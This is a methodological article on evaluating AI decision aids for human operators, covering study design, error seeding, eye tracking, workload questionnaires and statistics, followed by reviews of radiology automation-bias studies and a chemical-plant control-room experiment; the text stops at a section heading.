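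The company will install the box only if both claims hold. The 15-point limit is a judgement about acceptable risk, so the people responsible for the plant's safety should set it before anyone sees a result. A secondary question is whether the box changes workload, as measured by the raw TLX.

The most detailed official advice on such studies is *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. It covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, and recommends fixing the hypotheses, success criteria and statistical analysis in advance. The guidance isn't binding, and much of it applies just as well to a control room.

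### Choosing the operators and the faults

The company recruits 40 operators, from newcomers to veterans, at several plants and excludes anyone who helped design the box. The FDA warns that a few people with similar training, such as radiologists from a single clinic, may not represent everyone who will use the software. Students are easier to recruit. Participants in the formaldehyde plant study had an average age of 25, according to Amazu and colleagues, so the results may not hold for someone who has run a plant for 20 years.

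An aid's effect can depend on the user's experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for bulging blood vessels in brain scans with and without AI. At places that the AI wrongly marked, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no bulge in 63% of their ratings without the AI, but in only 23% with it. For the three most experienced, the figure was 63% in both conditions. Three people per group is very few, but a study with only experienced radiologists might have found no problem.

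The evaluators prepare 40 faults that the developers did not use to build or adjust the box. Two senior engineers who aren't taking part agree on the correct action for each one. The faults arrive about every three minutes, far more often than in a real plant. People judge cases differently when they expect many to be abnormal, an effect the FDA calls context bias. The study can therefore show how operators respond to a fault, but not whether they would notice one after six quiet hours.

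### Having each operator work both ways

If each operator works both with and without the box, the evaluators can compare people with themselves. If the company instead gave the box to half the operators and compared the two groups, the large differences in speed and skill between operators would obscure its effect. Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, found that 83% of 29 studies of machine learning aids tested the same people with and without the aid.

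The evaluators divide the faults into two sets of 20, A and B, and randomly assign ten operators to each of four orders:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A without the box | Set B with the box |
| 2 | Set B without the box | Set A with the box |
| 3 | Set A with the box | Set B without the box |
| 4 | Set B with the box | Set A without the box |

This arrangement is called counterbalancing. If everyone gets 10 seconds faster in the second session through practice, this favors the box in groups 1 and 2 and the ordinary panel in groups 3 and 4, so it cancels out. The same applies if set B is harder.

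Another option is a sequential design, in which the operator first decides alone and then sees the suggestion for the same fault. The operator's mood and skill hardly change between the two decisions because they are so close together. But the FDA notes that the aided decision also gets extra time, and people may put less effort into the first decision knowing that help is coming. The guidance suggests leaving some randomly chosen cases unaided and not revealing which until the person has made the first decision. A sequential design suits an aid that people consult as a second opinion, but the suggestion box appears while the operator is still working, so the company keeps the two conditions separate.

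### Washout and carry-over

A washout is a gap between sessions that lets the effects of the first one fade. The FDA recommends at least four weeks for studies in which people judge the same cases twice, so that they don't remember their earlier answers. Nuutinen and Leskelä found gaps ranging from a few hours to two months. They point out that a long gap also has a drawback, because people may gain experience or change how they judge cases in the meantime.

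No operator in the company's study sees the same fault twice, so memory of particular faults matters less. The evaluators still leave four weeks between sessions, because people may also carry habits from one session to the next. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified 60 fictional tissue samples with the help of an AI that consistently made one type of error, then classified 25 more without it. They could adopt the AI's bias and repeat it on their own, even though the correct rule was simple and they had been told it.

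Counterbalancing doesn't remove this carry-over, because the carry-over affects only people who used the aid first. If they keep making the aid's mistakes, unaided performance looks worse than it should and the aid looks better. The evaluators can reduce the risk by having the aid make varied errors instead of repeating one. They can also check the result by comparing only the first sessions, which no earlier condition could have influenced. With two groups of 20 people, that comparison has 80% power to detect only large effects, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

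### Training and instructions

Operators need enough practice to use the panel and the box fluently, or the first session will partly measure how fast they learn. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, readers got an introduction to each question and to the AI, then practised on five cases. Only five of the studies that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed reported any training.

Training also affects how much people trust the aid. Kim and colleagues showed their radiologists five scans on which the AI was right, partly to build trust in it. *Check the box!*, a paper on hiring software, cites research in which people who saw the system make errors in training later checked it more. Either approach can be valid, but the company should train participants the way it would train operators for the real plant.

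The wording of the instructions can also affect how people use the aid. Vicente and Matute told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The first group followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, though the two statements mean the same thing. The company therefore uses the wording it plans to put in the operating manual and reports it in full.

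### Making the aid wrong on purpose

Suppose the real box is wrong for 2% of faults. An operator would see an average of 0.4 wrong suggestions in 20 faults, too few to test the second claim. The evaluators therefore make the box wrong for 4 faults in each set, a practice called error seeding. The 40 operators see 160 wrong suggestions in total. Twenty operators also deal with each of these faults without the box, which shows how hard the fault is on its own.

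Suppose operators take the wrong action this often:

| | Without the box | With the box |
|---|---|---|
| Faults where the suggestion is right | 10% | 3% |
| Faults where the suggestion is wrong | 10% | 40% |

If the box had always been right, the study would have found that it cut wrong actions by 70%, but would not have detected the 30-point increase when the suggestion is wrong, which is double the limit in the second claim.

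An average over all the faults would be just as misleading, because it depends on how many errors the evaluators put in. If the box is wrong for a share p of faults, then:

wrong actions with the box = 3% × (1 − p) + 40% × p

With the seeded error rate of 20%, this gives 10.4%, so the box appears useless. With the real rate of 2%, it gives 3.7%, so the box prevents many more mistakes than it causes. The break-even point is an error rate of about 19%. Even below that rate, the company has to consider which mistakes are worse, because preventing ten minor production losses may not justify causing one implosion.

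The formula also assumes that people would follow wrong advice equally often at any error rate, which is unlikely. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a general finding that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, though by less than the improvement warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower. Operators who get wrong advice on one fault in five will therefore probably be more careful than those who get it on one in fifty. If operators actually followed wrong advice 80% of the time instead of 40%, the total at a 2% error rate would be 4.5%.

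The timing of the errors matters for a similar reason. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people tend to underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless. An error on the first fault could make an operator wary for the whole session, so the evaluators randomize the positions of the errors separately for each operator. A long run of correct suggestions followed by a single error, as in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, is closer to real use but gives only one observation per person.

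The seeded errors should also resemble mistakes the aid makes in practice. Any operator would reject a nitrogen flow of 5,600 cubic metres an hour, but 2.6 instead of 5.6 is easy to miss. Evaluators who want to measure the aid's average benefit can instead choose cases on which it is right about as often as usual. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (2026) matched the AI's accuracy on the test cases to its accuracy on the full collection of scans. Such a sample contains fewer errors when the aid is more accurate, so it is better for measuring average benefit than safety.

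After the second session, the evaluators tell the operators which suggestions were wrong. Telling them matters more than usual because people can continue to make mistakes they picked up from an aid, and these operators will return to a real plant.

### Keeping the display and the timing comparable

If the box takes up a quarter of the screen, removing it and letting the other panels expand would make the graph larger and move it in the unaided condition. This could change gaze regardless of what the operators were thinking. The company instead leaves every other panel where it is and fills the space with a static panel of the same size and brightness. Matching the brightness also helps with the pupil measurements.

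Even with identical layouts, time spent looking at the box leaves less time for the other displays. Suppose an operator without the box looks at the pressure graph for 18 of 60 seconds, or 30%. With the box, the same operator reads suggestions for 24 seconds and divides the remaining 36 in the same proportions as before, so the graph gets 10.8 seconds, or 18% of the total. The graph still gets 30% of the time not spent on the box, so the drop to 18% does not by itself show that the operator is neglecting it. To judge whether 10.8 seconds is enough to check the suggestion, the evaluators score whether the operator looked at the necessary readings before accepting it.

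Aided trials may be shorter than unaided ones. An operator who looks at a graph 30% of the time does so for 36 seconds in a two-minute trial and 18 seconds in a one-minute trial. Comparisons of total looking time between conditions should therefore allow for the length of the trials.

To connect gaze with events, the evaluators have the simulator send a message to the eye tracker whenever an alarm sounds, a suggestion appears or the operator acts. If they relied on two separate clocks and one ran 0.01% fast, the clocks would differ by 0.36 seconds after an hour, which is longer than many fixations. The operator might then seem to have looked at the graph after accepting the suggestion instead of before.

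Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 5*, describe a study in which a last-minute change to the code sent such messages before the recording had started, so the tracker never stored them. They also describe a large study of children in which researchers had already tested 1,500 participants when they discovered, while preparing the analysis, that the faces shown were not properly counterbalanced. Writing the analysis first and running it on a few pilot sessions would probably have caught both problems within a day.

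### When to give the questionnaires

Each session has four blocks of five faults, and a block takes about 15 minutes. Operators fill in the NASA-TLX after every block, and the evaluators average the four scores for each session. The evaluators instruct operators to count any checking of suggestions as part of the work.

Operators fill in the SUS once, at the end of the session with the box and before the evaluators reveal the errors. If the company wants to compare the box with the ordinary panel, operators should also fill in the SUS after the session without the box, rating the whole display both times. Questions about trust should come last, because asking people whether they trust the box may prompt them to start checking it.

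### How many operators

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. With a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, detecting a paired effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes about 34 people. The company recruits 40 so that it can lose six and still have enough. Comparing two separate groups would take about 64 people in each, or 128 in total, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

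For the paired comparison, "half a standard deviation" refers to the differences between each person's two scores. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide to showing that an effect is too small to matter, uses this formula for their spread:

SD of differences = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions, and r is the correlation between people's scores in them. If NASA-TLX scores have a standard deviation of 15 in both conditions and a correlation of 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 15, so 34 people are enough to detect a change of 7.5 points. With a correlation of 0.8, 34 people are enough to detect a change of 4.7 points. A pilot study gives rough estimates of the standard deviations and the correlation.

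### Why 1,600 trials are not 1,600 people

Forty operators dealing with 40 faults each produce 1,600 trials, but an operator who accepts one wrong suggestion is more likely than others to accept the next. The trials are therefore not independent, and a test that treats them as independent will exaggerate how certain the result is. Kim and colleagues, for example, based their sample size on 360 readings, which came from only nine radiologists. A common formula shows how much information repeated trials contain:

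effective number = number of trials ÷ (1 + (trials per person − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 if trials from the same person are no more alike than trials from different people, and 1 if each person's trials are identical. With 4 wrong suggestions per person and an ICC of 0.3, the 160 wrong suggestions give as much information as 160 ÷ 1.9, or about 84, independent ones. The margin of error around the 40% who followed wrong advice is about 10 points either way instead of 8.

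The simplest solution is to calculate one average per operator for each condition and compare the two averages with a paired test. This treats the 40 people as 40 observations, but it ignores that the faults are also a sample. All 160 wrong suggestions come from eight faults, and eight other faults might have given a different result.

A mixed model allows for both kinds of variation. For the time taken to act, it has this form:

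time = overall average + effect of the box + effect of the session + operator's usual speed + operator's own response to the box + difficulty of the fault + remaining variation

The model estimates the effect of the box while accounting for trials that share an operator or a fault. For wrong actions, which either happen or don't, researchers use a version that predicts probabilities. For medical images, the FDA recommends a related approach called multireader multicase analysis, in which confidence intervals reflect variation between readers and between cases. It has the most statistical power for a given number of cases when every reader judges every case.

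### Thirty chances to find something

A study with this many instruments requires many statistical tests. Four areas of the screen with five gaze measures each make 20 tests. The six NASA-TLX subscales, the SUS, pupil size, blink rate and total time bring the number to 30. If the box has no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Gaze measures overlap, so the real chance is probably lower, but still far above 5%.

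The company avoids most of this problem by naming its two main claims in advance. It can test each at the 5% level because it will install the box only if both succeed, so a lucky result on one isn't enough. If either claim alone were enough, it would need a stricter level. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives about 0.17% for 30 tests. The evaluators report the other gaze results as exploratory, or ideas to test in another study.

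### Missing data and exclusions

When operators look down to read a box at the bottom of the screen, their eyelids may cover part of the pupil, which can cause the tracker to lose data. If it loses 5% of the data without the box and 20% with it, an operator who looks at the graph for 18 seconds in both conditions would be recorded as looking for 17.1 seconds without the box and 14.4 with it, an apparent drop of 16%. Dividing by the time with valid data corrects this if the losses are spread evenly, but not if they occur mainly when people look at the box.

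The evaluators can show how much missing data could matter by calculating the extremes. Suppose operators followed 64 of the 160 wrong suggestions. They looked at the necessary readings in 30 of these cases and didn't look in 24, and the tracker lost track of their eyes in the other 10. They therefore didn't look in between 24 and 34 of the 64 cases, or 38% to 53%.

Exclusion rules should depend on the quality of the recording and apply equally to both conditions. The company decides in advance to drop a trial's gaze data if more than a quarter of it is missing, but to keep the operator's decisions and questionnaires. Excluding operators entirely for missing gaze data would tend to remove people whose glasses or eyelids make their eyes hard to track, leaving a less representative group. Excluding operators because they didn't check the suggestions would remove the behaviour the study is meant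 to measure.

The company preregisters all this by publishing a dated plan before the main study begins, listing the claims, areas of interest, time windows, exclusion rules and statistical model. Hessels and colleagues argue that pilot studies are not a way of cheating. Researchers can use pilots to decide what to put in the plan, as long as they test the final claims on new data. Later changes are sometimes necessary, and readers can judge them if the company reports what changed and why.

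### When the workload scores don't differ

Suppose 36 operators have complete NASA-TLX scores. Their average score is 1.5 points lower with the box, and the standard deviation of the differences is 12. A paired t-test gives p = 0.46, so the change is not significant. This result doesn't show that the box had no effect on workload, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and the claim was almost always based on a non-significant result.

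An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The company has to say beforehand what that is, and chooses 5 points in either direction. The standard error is 12 ÷ √36 = 2, and the test has two parts:

- Is the change reliably above −5? (−1.5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 1.75
- Is the change reliably below +5? (−1.5 − 5) ÷ 2 = −3.25

With 36 people, the first number has to be at least 1.69 and the second at most −1.69. Both are, so the company can conclude that any average change in the score is smaller than 5 points. The 90% confidence interval of −4.9 to 1.9 leads to the same conclusion, because it lies entirely within the limits.

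With only 16 operators and the same average and spread, the interval would run from −6.8 to 3.8. The study would show neither a significant difference nor equivalence, so it would be inconclusive. Even with 36 operators, the company was somewhat lucky to show equivalence. If the true difference is zero, it would need about 50 operators for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

When nothing else suggests a limit, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. This is practical, but it gives small studies wide limits, so a team with few participants could call workload "equivalent" despite quite a large change. For a decision aid, it is better to ask experienced operators or look at earlier studies of the same control room to find out what size of change has consequences.

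### What the report must state

Readers can judge the evaluation only if the report includes:

- the claims, limits and analysis plan, with the date of the preregistration and any later changes
- who took part, how the company recruited them, their experience and how it chose their number
- where the faults came from, who decided the correct actions and whether the developers had seen the faults
- the order of conditions, the gap between sessions, the training and the exact instructions about the aid's reliability
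- the aid's version, how often and in what way it was wrong, and where the errors came in the session
- pictures of both displays with the areas of interest marked, and how the evaluators matched gaze to events
- when operators filled in each questionnaire, which version they used, and the averages for all six NASA-TLX subscales
- results for right and wrong suggestions separately, next to unaided results on the same faults
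- the number of people, faults and trials in each analysis, and how the model handled repeated trials
- every outcome measured, including those that showed nothing, with confidence intervals
- the exclusions and gaze data loss in each condition; Dunn and colleagues give a model sentence saying how the losses were distributed across participants, conditions and time

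## Studies of radiologists reading with AI

Radiology is well suited to eye-tracking studies of decision aids because most of the evidence is in the image, and a biopsy or later scan usually shows whether the radiologist was right. Two recent studies found that AI changed how much of an image radiologists looked at, but in opposite directions.

### Visual search before AI

van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues (2016), in *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, reviewed eye-tracking research in radiology from 1994 to 2015. They describe expert search as a quick impression of the whole image followed by a slower inspection of suspicious spots. In early experiments, expert radiologists could identify abnormal images within about a quarter of a second, which leaves no time to search. Experts also fixated on abnormalities sooner than novices, typically within 0.5 to 2 seconds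 in mammograms (breast X-rays) and CT scans.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious spots, is older than today's AI. A doctoral thesis by Gommers (2026), *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, summarises two gaze studies of CAD. Drew and colleagues found that people using CAD searched a smaller area than people without it. Klein and colleagues found that CAD improved performance but also reduced eye movements and search time. These studies mostly used older systems or people who weren't radiologists, so they didn't establish whether radiologists with modern AI would search the same way.

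### Twelve radiologists and 150 mammograms

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tested 12 Dutch screening radiologists on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists first read all the examinations without AI, then read them again at least 52 days later with a commercial AI system. The system displayed a risk category, from low to very high, as soon as they opened an examination, and they could click a button to see which spots it had marked.

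For each examination, the radiologist moved a slider to show how suspicious it looked, and the software recorded its position as a score from 0 to 100. The radiologist separately decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologists recalled, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall.

The main result was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), calculated from the slider scores. If a radiologist recalled every woman with a score above 60, for example, they would catch some share of the cancers and also recall some share of the women without cancer. The curve plots these two shares against each other for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it,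 counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

With 75 women in each group, there are 75 × 75 = 5,625 possible pairs of one woman from each group. An AUC of 0.93 means that a radiologist's scores put about 390 of these pairs in the wrong order, and an AUC of 0.97 means about 170.

| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
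| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of breast area covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on cancers | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on a cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

The AI clearly helped radiologists rank the examinations, but the evidence that it improved their recall decisions is weaker. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.99, so the radiologists would have ranked the examinations even better by copying its scores.

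Although average reading times were similar with and without AI, radiologists using AI spent less time on examinations it rated low risk (20.1 seconds instead of 25.1) and more on those it rated medium-high (47.2 seconds instead of 36.7). In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores reassured radiologists and high scores prompted a second look. AI might save time in ordinary screening, where most women are healthy.

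The researchers also sorted the missed cancers by gaze, as Kundel and Nodine had done for lung nodules. Converting the percentages in Gommers's thesis into approximate numbers gives:

| Missed cancers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist never fixated on the area | 21 | 10 |
| Fixated for up to 1 second | 50 | 24 |
| Fixated for longer | 94 | 81 |
| Total | 165 | 115 |

Misses without a long look fell by about half and misses after a long look fell much less, but the differences in the percentages were not statistically significant. Most of the misses with AI (86 of 115) occurred even though the system had rated the examination medium-high or very high risk.

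### Three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists look for lung nodules and larger masses in 180 chest X-rays. Boxes marked suspicious spots from the start. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves to produce 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, but told the radiologists that they came from an AI with those figures. Of the 120 X-rays with a nodule or mass, 96 had a correct box, 12 had no box and 12 had a box in the wrong place. Of the 60 without one, 12 had a false box.

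With boxes, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer per image, found the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. Their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The researchers describe this pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly".

These gaze results come only from the 96 X-rays with correct boxes, so they don't show what happened when the boxes were wrong. All three radiologists also read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. The boxes had mixed effects on accuracy:

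| | Sensitivity without boxes | Sensitivity with boxes | Specificity without boxes | Specificity with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67.5% | 80.8% | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| Radiologist 2 | 79.2% | 80.8% | 63.3% | 81.7% |
| Radiologist 3 | 60.0% | 79.2% | 96.7% | 86.7% |

The false boxes caused little of the drop in specificity for Radiologists 1 and 3. In the session with boxes, these two radiologists raised 22 false alarms, 19 of them on healthy X-rays that had no box. In the other session, they raised only 5 false alarms on these unboxed X-rays, which looked exactly the same in both sessions.

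The preprint of the same paper (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) also gives reading times for these healthy X-rays without boxes. The session labels in its appendix appear to be swapped, because its figures for correct boxes match the main results only if the labels are reversed. In the session with boxes, Radiologist 1 typically took 17.6 seconds on these X-rays, compared with 10.4 in the other session, and Radiologist 3 took 18.5 seconds, compared with 9.9. That is a larger increase than on the X-rays with correct boxes, so time spent checking boxes can't explain it. Perhaps people are slower and more suspicious the first time they do a task, or perhaps these two radiologists searched harder because they knew the AI missed one lesion in five.

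Radiologist 2 behaved quite differently. In the session with boxes, this radiologist correctly cleared 47 of the 48 healthy X-rays on which the AI drew no box, typically taking 4.1 seconds on each. In the session without boxes, the radiologist cleared 31 of the same X-rays and typically took 16.8 seconds. But on the 12 X-rays where the AI missed the lesion and drew no box, the radiologist was right only twice in the session with boxes, compared with 8 times in the session without them. The radiologist seems to have treated the absence of a box as a sign that the X-ray was healthy.

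### Why coverage fell in one study and rose in the other

Coverage was lower in the second session of both studies. Radiologists used AI in the second session of Gommers and colleagues' mammography study and in the first session of Matsumoto and colleagues' study. If people search less widely when they repeat a set of images, coverage would be lower with AI in Gommers and colleagues' study and higher with AI in Matsumoto and colleagues' study, even if AI had no effect. Order is probably not the whole explanation, because the mammogram readers didn't get faster in their second session, but neither study can separate the effect of AI from the effect of order.

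The displays also differed. The boxes on the chest X-rays were visible from the start, so radiologists could look at them first and then use the extra time to search the rest of the lungs. The mammogram readers saw only a risk category until they clicked, which may also explain why they did not find the cancers any sooner with AI.

The two studies measured different things. Gommers and colleagues counted the area within 2.5 degrees of each fixation. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted every square that the gaze path crossed or came close to, including during saccades. This measure rises when someone looks back and forth between a box and the other lung, even if they inspect nothing in between. The gaze path was 2,076 pixels longer with boxes, or about 48 cm on the screen.

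The tasks differed too. A mammogram reader compares four images, two of each breast, whereas the chest X-ray study used single images. Gommers and colleagues calculated coverage for all their examinations, but Matsumoto and colleagues did so only for images with a correctly marked lesion. The chest X-ray study also had only three radiologists, a very small sample given that the change in coverage among the 12 mammogram readers ranged from a fall of 5.2 points to a rise of 1.7.

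### Efficient search or neglect

Gommers and colleagues interpret the lower coverage as a sign of a more efficient search. Their radiologists ranked the examinations more accurately while looking at less of the healthy tissue. Experts sometimes search this way without AI. van der Gijp and colleagues cite two chest X-ray studies in which more expert readers covered less of the image, but also two chest CT studies that linked higher coverage to better performance.

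Experts can skip an area because their first impression, based on years of practice, is that it is normal. Radiologists using AI may instead skip it because the AI didn't mark it, which is safe only if the AI is right.

The mammogram study would have produced much the same results if radiologists had neglected whatever the AI left unmarked. The AI rated none of the 75 cancers low risk, so this neglect would have done little harm to their performance. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that lower coverage could increase the risk of missing cancers that the AI doesn't detect.

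The AI underrated four cancers, giving them only an intermediate rating. Radiologists recalled these women in 19 of 48 readings with AI and 22 of 48 without it. One of the women had an ill-defined mass, and eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her when reading alone, but only four did with AI. That drop is worrying, but four cancers are too few to support a general conclusion.

The thesis also reports that, in the AI session, radiologists covered 7.5% of the breast before they clicked to see the AI's marks and 4.7% afterwards. Gommers and colleagues think that holding back the marks let radiologists start with their usual search, but 7.5% is well below the 11.1% they covered without AI. Their search may have been shorter even before they saw the marks, either because the risk category reassured them or because they knew the marks were one click away.

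To tell whether radiologists using AI search efficiently or neglect unmarked areas, researchers need gaze data on cancers that the AI missed, from a study in which half the radiologists use AI first. If the search is just efficient, radiologists should look at these cancers about as often with AI as without it, and recall as many of the women. If they neglect unmarked areas, they should look at these cancers less often and miss more of them. They could also look just as often but recall fewer women, which would mean the AI had changed their judgement rather than their search.

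Such a study would have to be large. When reading without AI, the mammogram readers missed a cancer they had never fixated on in only 21 of 900 readings. At that rate, 10 radiologists reading 14 cancers would produce about three such misses, though cancers that an AI misses are probably harder to see. The area that counts as "looking at the cancer" would also have to be small. Gommers and colleagues extended it 3 degrees beyond the edge of the cancer, so a glance at healthy tissue nearby would have counted.

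### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone, then again with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something.

For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they read with AI. They also made slightly fewer fixations with AI, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

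The gaze data hardly explain the large drop in sensitivity. Over 30 seconds, the difference in fixation rate amounts to about one fixation. Both rates are far below the usual three to five fixations per second, so the researchers may have counted only some fixations. More importantly, a fixation rate doesn't show whether anyone looked at the cancer. The average fixation also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, links this change to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract links it to the healthy cases with false marks.

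On those healthy cases, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. The researchers suggest that people dismiss false marks more easily than they notice missing ones. But readers would also have lower sensitivity and higher specificity if they had become less willing to recall anyone in the second session. Their sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help show whether this happened.

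A second experiment in Gommers's thesis avoids the problem of order. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, in random order, without AI, with AI marks on request and with AI marks visible immediately. The set included many examinations on which the AI did badly.

| AUC | No AI | Marks on request | Marks immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score was good (102 examinations) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
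| AI score was poor (48 examinations) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that radiologists usually gave the healthy women higher scores than the women with cancer. Radiologists apparently also tended to misjudge the examinations that the AI got wrong, and using the AI made their readings of these examinations significantly worse. Showing the marks only when radiologists clicked for them did not clearly protect against this. The percentages in the thesis imply that the poor group contained only nine cancers. Radiologists recalled these women in 22 of 81 readings without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with marks visible immediately, but these differences were not statistically significant.

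This experiment is better evidence of automation bias than the others because order can't explain the result. Gommers also recorded the radiologists' gaze but had not yet analysed it when she wrote the thesis. Those recordings could show whether the radiologists looked at the nine cancers, though nine is a small sample.

### Gaze and workload together

Imaging studies that combine gaze with the NASA-TLX are hard to find. Two studies from 2025 come close, but one used its own questionnaire and the other used pupil size.

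In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight readers, from medical students to radiology residents, reported on 35 chest X-rays. They wrote the report freely, filled in a form, or corrected a form that an AI had filled in. After each session, they rated their experience, including "cognitive ease", as low, neutral or high.

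| | Free text | Empty form | Form filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Time fixating on the report | 11 s | 5 s | 4 s |
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The comparison with the empty form is the most useful part of the design, because it shows that 51 of the 63 seconds saved per X-ray came from using a form instead of free text. The researchers found no significant difference in gaze between the two kinds of form. The AI mainly improved accuracy, although the readers still agreed with the experts less than the AI alone did (kappa 0.81). The readers preferred the form filled in by AI, but a three-point rating of ease is too coarse to show how much effort the AI saved.

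Paalvast, Sevenster and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology AI Lab*, estimated workload from pupil size instead of a questionnaire. Four radiologists read 32 chest CT scans with and without marks that people had made to imitate an AI's. Average reading time was similar, at 3.9 minutes with marks and 4.1 without. With the marks, pupils were 0.06 to 0.11 mm narrower, and fixations were shorter and more numerous. The researchers interpret these changes as signs of lower cognitive load and greater competence, but van der Gijp and colleagues expect skilled readers to need fewer fixations. The version with marks also added images to the screen, and a slightly brighter display could narrow pupils by that much.

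## Studies of control rooms and drone command

In a control room or drone command centre, the evidence is spread over several screens and changes while the person is deciding, whereas a radiologist can study an image that stays the same. The formaldehyde plant experiment is useful because the researchers recorded gaze, pupil size, heart rate, workload and situation awareness together. They have published the results in several papers, which sometimes contradict one another.

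### Three faults in the formaldehyde plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes four groups with different kinds of support. The operator sits in front of three screens: an overview of the plant, a close-up of whichever section they open, and the support panel. Two of the groups differed only in the suggestion box, which 25 people had and 23 did not.

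Two programs produce the suggestions. One is an influence diagram, a model of how the plant's readings and the operator's decisions affect each other. It looks for readings that don't fit together, such as a low nitrogen flow while the automatic control is on, and finds a fault that would explain them. It then predicts the next ten minutes and calculates a range for the setting, such as 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. The other program, which learned by trial and error, picks an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the range, the box displays only the range.

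Everyone dealt with three faults in the same order:

1. The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the operator also has to reduce the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure.
3. A temperature control fails in the heat recovery section. Changing the cooling water flow doesn't help, so the operator calls a supervisor, who sends someone to repair it. Meanwhile, the operator has to stop the reactor from overheating.

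Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared how long 21 people from each group took to make their first control action and to enter the correct setting:

| | Without the box | With the box | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1, first action | 276 s | 107 s | <0.01 |
| Fault 1, correct setting | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Fault 2, first action | 267 s | 63 s | <0.01 |
| Fault 2, correct setting | 361 s | 155 s | <0.01 |
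| Fault 3, first action | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Fault 3, correct setting | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

The box clearly helped people start sooner on the first two faults, but clearly helped them finish sooner only on the second. On the first, people with the box started 169 seconds earlier but reached the correct setting only 80 seconds earlier. They may have stopped to check the procedures before entering a value. They may also have kept adjusting the valve, because the recommended value changes with the state of the plant.

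On the third fault, the recommended cooling temperature rose and fell in waves, so following it exactly would have meant changing the setting constantly. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, think this was too hard for a person to do. Although the box made people faster, the paper reports that the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

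None of the three scenarios tested what people do when the decision aid is wrong, so the experiment cannot measure automation bias. It can show only whether correct advice changed how people worked.

### Did the box reduce workload?

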